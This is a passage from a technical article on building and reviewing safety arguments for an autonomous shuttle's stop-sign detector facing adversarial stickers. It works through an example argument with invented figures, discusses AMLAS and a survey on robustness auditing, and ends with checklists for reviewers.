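The fog test has a similar gap. It is meant to show that the detector spots signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale, but Hawkins doesn't report how well human drivers do.

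If a detector can't cope with thick fog, engineers may restrict the vehicle to lighter fog. This is fair even after a failed test, because an operator can keep vehicles in the depot when the fog is thick. The shuttle's provider can't do the same with stickers, because it has no control over the size attackers use. The example's robustness requirement includes signs with 10% or 50% of the surface obscured, but an accidental covering is much easier to cope with than a pattern computed to fool the network, so a detector could pass at 50% and still fail against an adversarial sticker covering 10%.

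### AMLAS and other published arguments

Hawkins works at the University of York, which produced AMLAS, a widely used method for building safety arguments about machine-learning components. AMLAS provides argument patterns for each stage of development, such as setting requirements, managing data, training and verification. Developers fill in the patterns with details of their own systems.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the system's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, as an input. A completed AMLAS argument for the sign detector could therefore provide strong support for the claim that the detector meets the 0.5% limit, but the shuttle's wider safety case would have to justify the limit itself. AMLAS also concentrates on assurance during development, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points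 out. The provider needs another way to show that the argument still holds after a year on the road, when attackers may have more effective stickers.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) similarly focuses on how to combine different kinds of evidence into an argument that a system meets its numerical acceptance criteria. It states that an argument for the adequacy of the safety requirements is also essential, but doesn't develop one. That is reasonable for a paper about evidence, but a provider that follows only this kind of guidance will end up with a detailed argument that its system meets its acceptance criteria and almost nothing to justify those criteria.

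### The shuttle's argument

The shuttle's argument begins with a top-level claim:

> When the shuttle operates on its approved route, in daylight and at up to 20 km/h, stickers on stop signs will cause on average no more than one harmful event in 100,000 years of operation.

The context is one software version, one route with its list of junctions, and the threat model set out earlier, in which a single flat sticker covers at most 10% of the sign. Six claims support the top-level claim. All the figures are invented.

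1. One harmful event in 100,000 shuttle-years is an acceptable risk from stickers. The evidence is the vehicle approval authority's signed decision, with the accident records it used.
2. If stickers succeed on no more than 0.5% of attacked approaches, the harm stays within that rate. The evidence is the risk formula, with a source for every input.
3. The threat model covers the stickers that attackers are likely to use. The evidence is a record of past tampering and a trial in which inspection staff looked for test stickers without knowing where they were.
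4. No sticker within the threat model succeeds on more than 0.5% of approaches. The evidence is the testers' search for strong designs, followed by 947 approaches with each of the strongest and at most one success per design.
5. When the camera misses a sign, the second layer fails at most 1% of the time, even if the attacker also targets that layer. The evidence is 299 trials with the shuttle's satellite positioning jammed and no failures, plus records showing that road crews entered every temporary sign in the map before putting it up.
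6. The operator will keep these conditions true and withdraw the shuttle if it can't. The evidence is the cleaning log, the shuttle's reports of missed signs, and the name of the manager who can stop the service.

Only claim 4 is about passing the robustness test. The other five support the limit, and an argument that consists only of a test report leaves them out. The process claim isn't in the list because following a standard isn't a reason to think the junction is safe. Following one does help a reviewer trust the records behind claim 4.

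Each number also needs a reason of its own. The last column shows what depends on it.

| Number | Reason for it | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful event in 100,000 shuttle-years | A tenth of what the authority allows for running stop signs for any reason | Halving the allowance halves the limit to 0.25% |
| 20 attacked approaches a year | One sticker a year, 20 trips a day and cleaning every night | With a sticker every month, the limit is about 0.04% |
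| 1% failure of the second layer | A complete map and the jamming trials | At 2%, the limit is 0.25% |
| 1% chance of harm after both layers fail | Traffic counts at the busiest junction on the route, which an attacker could choose | At 10%, the limit is 0.05% |
| 10% of the sign | The largest sticker that staff might overlook | At 15%, the testers must repeat the search and the test |
| 40 to 10 metres | The camera's range, and the stopping distance at 20 km/h | A higher speed shortens the stretch and requires a new test |
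| 95% confidence | Convention, which the authority has accepted | With no success allowed, 99% takes 919 approaches instead of 598 |

The authority's total allowance is one harmful event in 10,000 shuttle-years. It chose this figure because bus drivers on similar routes injure somebody by running a stop sign about once in 2,000 bus-years, and it wanted the shuttle to be five times safer. Someone could object that ten times would be better, or that passengers who can't brake deserve more protection than bus drivers provide. The authority can't settle these objections by calculation, but readers can at least see from the argument which choices they might dispute.

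The weakest step is in claim 4, which covers every sticker within the threat model, although the testers know only how often their strongest stickers succeed. In ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, an assurance claim point marks a place in the argument where the provider adds separate support for an assumption, a step of reasoning or a piece of evidence. Here the support could be a log of the last month of searching, which produced no stronger sticker, and a second team's failure to find one using a different method. This still wouldn't prove the claim, so the provider should claim only that it has found no counterexample after a search of stated size.

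### The strongest doubts

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides general templates for handling defeaters and for arguing that evidence deserves confidence. If a provider includes the defeaters in its argument, the reviewer does not have to guess whether anyone considered them.

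The most serious doubt about the shuttle concerns attacks outside the 10% budget. The budget is based on the assumption that staff notice larger stickers, but staff clean the signs at night. If somebody put a sticker over 20% of a sign at nine in the morning, it would stay there for the rest of the day's trips.

If that sticker worked every time and stayed up for a full day, the shuttle would miss the sign on 20 approaches. With a 1% chance that the second layer fails and a 1% chance of harm after that, the expected harm is 0.002 events, or 200 times the yearly allowance for stickers. If the missed-sign reports described earlier lead staff to remove the sticker after it has worked about once, the expected harm falls to 0.0001 events. That is still ten times the allowance for stickers, so one such sticker a year would use up the authority's entire allowance for running stop signs.

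Tests with stickers covering 15% and 20% of the sign would show how much it matters if an attacker exceeds the 10% limit. If these stickers rarely succeed, exceeding the limit matters little. If they often succeed, the provider needs evidence that reporting covered signs works, such as unannounced trials in which someone covers a sign and times the response. Reporting also limits the damage from a new sticker design that stays within 10% but succeeds more often than any the testers found.

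Another doubt is that one attacker could defeat both layers together. The 299 jamming trials test this directly, and a shuttle that stops whenever it loses its position would probably do well in them. But jamming only blocks the signal. A more skilled attacker could transmit a false signal that places the shuttle on a different street, where no sign is expected. The provider can address this by showing that the shuttle checks its satellite position against its wheel movements and the landmarks its lidar recognises. The residual risk is an attacker who can beat those checks while a sticker is in place.

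The attack frequency may also be wrong. Three years of records without a sticker would support a rate below one a year with 95% confidence, provided that staff would have noticed one. But records from before the shuttle arrived are weak evidence, because nobody then had a reason to make adversarial stickers. A news story about the shuttle could change the rate in a day. Past data can't rule this out, so the argument should include a trigger for reopening the limit, such as a second sticker within twelve months.

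What the provider can't answer, it should declare in terms that the authority can accept or refuse:

> A sticker larger than 10% of the sign, or a stronger design than any we found, may hide a stop sign until staff remove the sticker. We expect each such sticker to cause about one missed sign and 0.0001 harmful events. We have no reliable estimate of how often this will happen. The operator will suspend the service after the first confirmed case. The authority accepts this risk until 30 November 2027.

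### What auditors say they need

In their 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues searched 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements for auditing the robustness of AI systems. They asked 128 practitioners to rate their agreement with each one. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree".

The requirement most directly about thresholds is that auditors who assess similar claims should use the same measures and the same rules for deciding whether a result is acceptable. Each audit should also state what it measured, how and under which conditions, and what result counts as acceptable. About 83% of respondents agreed with this requirement, but 11% disagreed, the highest share for any of the 43 requirements. The survey results list it as "Should use standardized robustness metrics", so the responses are better evidence of support for shared measures than for shared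 acceptance rules.

Shared rules can lead to different limits. Owotogbe and colleagues advise standards bodies against mandating a single test, metric or threshold, and want thresholds to fit the field and the level of risk. For example, two shuttle makers could use the same rule to derive their limits, with one getting 0.5% for a quiet route and the other 0.05% for a busy one.

The study measured support for the requirements, whose effectiveness nobody has yet tested in real robustness audits. The respondents were also fairly inexperienced. 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, another 41% had one to three years, and 57% were aged 18 to 24. Only about 8% of the people invited took part. People easily agree that an audit "should" do something sensible, so the high ratings are weak evidence that following the requirements would catch a bad limit.

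The comments may be more useful than the ratings. Two respondents pointed out that the list didn't cover parts supplied by other companies, and the researchers added a 44th requirement to cover those parts. This requirement matters for the shuttle if a supplier trains the sign detector. If the supplier updated the network without telling the provider, the test record would describe a detector no longer in the vehicle.

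### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should read the justification for the limit before looking at the test results. A reviewer who already knows that sticker attacks succeeded 3% of the time will find a 5% limit more reasonable than they should. Reviewers can also look for signs of the most common faults.

| Fault | Sign of it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The provider set the limit after seeing results | The limit is just above the measured rate, or first appears in a file newer than the trial data | Every dated version of the limit, and the date of the first result under attack |
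| The provider copied the budget from a benchmark | A budget of 8/255 for a road sign, or the software's default setting | Evidence of what an attacker can do, in the same units |
| The testers used weak attacks | The attack also fails on an undefended detector, or larger stickers work no better than small ones | Results at several sizes, the search log and an attack adapted to this network |
| An average hides a failing subgroup | One overall rate, with no breakdown by sign, light or weather | The number of approaches and successes in each condition |
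| Nobody owns the limit | A sentence such as "the risk was judged acceptable" | The name of the person who judged it, and what that person can stop |
| The argument has no expiry date | No review date and no list of events that reopen it | A date, the triggers, and the name of whoever follows new attacks |

None of these signs proves a fault. A provider may have honestly set a limit of 5% and then measured 4.8%. But it should be able to produce the dated files quickly, and a long delay is another sign of a possible fault.

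Weak attacks are the hardest fault to recognise from a report, because a failed attack and a robust system both produce a low attack success rate. A simple check is to keep enlarging the sticker until it covers the whole sign, at which point it must hide the sign. If the reported success rate is still near zero, something is wrong with the attack or with how the testers counted successes.

Breaking results down by condition can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the sticker succeeds on 20 of 10,000 test approaches, a rate of 0.2%, so the shuttle meets a 0.5% limit. If all 20 successes came from the 400 approaches in wet weather, the rate in the rain is 5%, ten times the limit, and an attacker can wait for rain. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend comparing robustness across the groups that matter to the claim and looking for causes in how the data were collected. The reviewer should also ask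 who chose the groups, since a provider could define them broadly enough to hide such differences.

The study's governance requirements help with ownership because they call for naming who is responsible for investigating a problem, deciding on a remedy and approving continued use. For the shuttle, different people may hold these roles, as the earlier division of labour suggested, but the reviewer needs to find one person who would have to act if a new sticker appeared. The argument should also state that approval lapses on the expiry date. If it only says "review annually", the shuttle could keep running when nobody does the review.

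### When the test is sound but the limit isn't justified

A reviewer will sometimes find that a provider tested carefully against a limit that nobody can explain. Suppose the provider declared a limit of 5% without giving a reason, then ran an excellent test and found, as in the earlier example, 12 successes in 400 approaches, which puts the true rate below about 4.8% with 95% confidence.

The reviewer may conclude that the shuttle meets the declared limit under the stated threat model, with the stickers that the testers found. The reviewer may not conclude that the shuttle is acceptably safe, or that it is unsafe. "Pass" would be misleading and "fail" would be unfair, so the report should separate the two findings:

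> The test supports the claim that the attack success rate is below 5%. The provider has not justified 5% as an acceptable limit. We therefore reach no conclusion on whether the risk is acceptable.

The measurement is still useful. With 20 attacked approaches a year and the failure rates assumed for the route, a success rate of 4.8% would cause about one harmful event in 10,000 shuttle-years. The reviewer can give the authority that figure and the assumptions behind it, and ask whether the risk is acceptable. Under the authority's decision described above, it isn't, because it would use up the whole allowance for running stop signs. The same success rate might be acceptable on a route where attackers could reach far fewer signs.

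The reviewer shouldn't quietly supply a better limit and then approve the shuttle against it, because the reviewer would then be responsible for a limit that nobody independent had checked. The provider should go back to the people responsible for the limit, who should derive it from the junction and not from the 12 successes they now know about. If they arrive at 5% or more for good reasons, the old test still counts, provided that the software and the threat model haven't changed, but if they arrive at 0.5%, the shuttle has failed.

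An unexplained limit matters less when the result is very good. If each of the strongest stickers had been tested in 5,990 independent approaches and never succeeded, the reviewer could be 95% confident that its true success rate was below 0.05%. That is a tenth of the 0.5% limit, so a poor explanation of the declared 5% would hardly affect the decision. The reviewer would still have to check the threat model, because a sticker the testers never considered could succeed no matter how many approaches they ran with the others.
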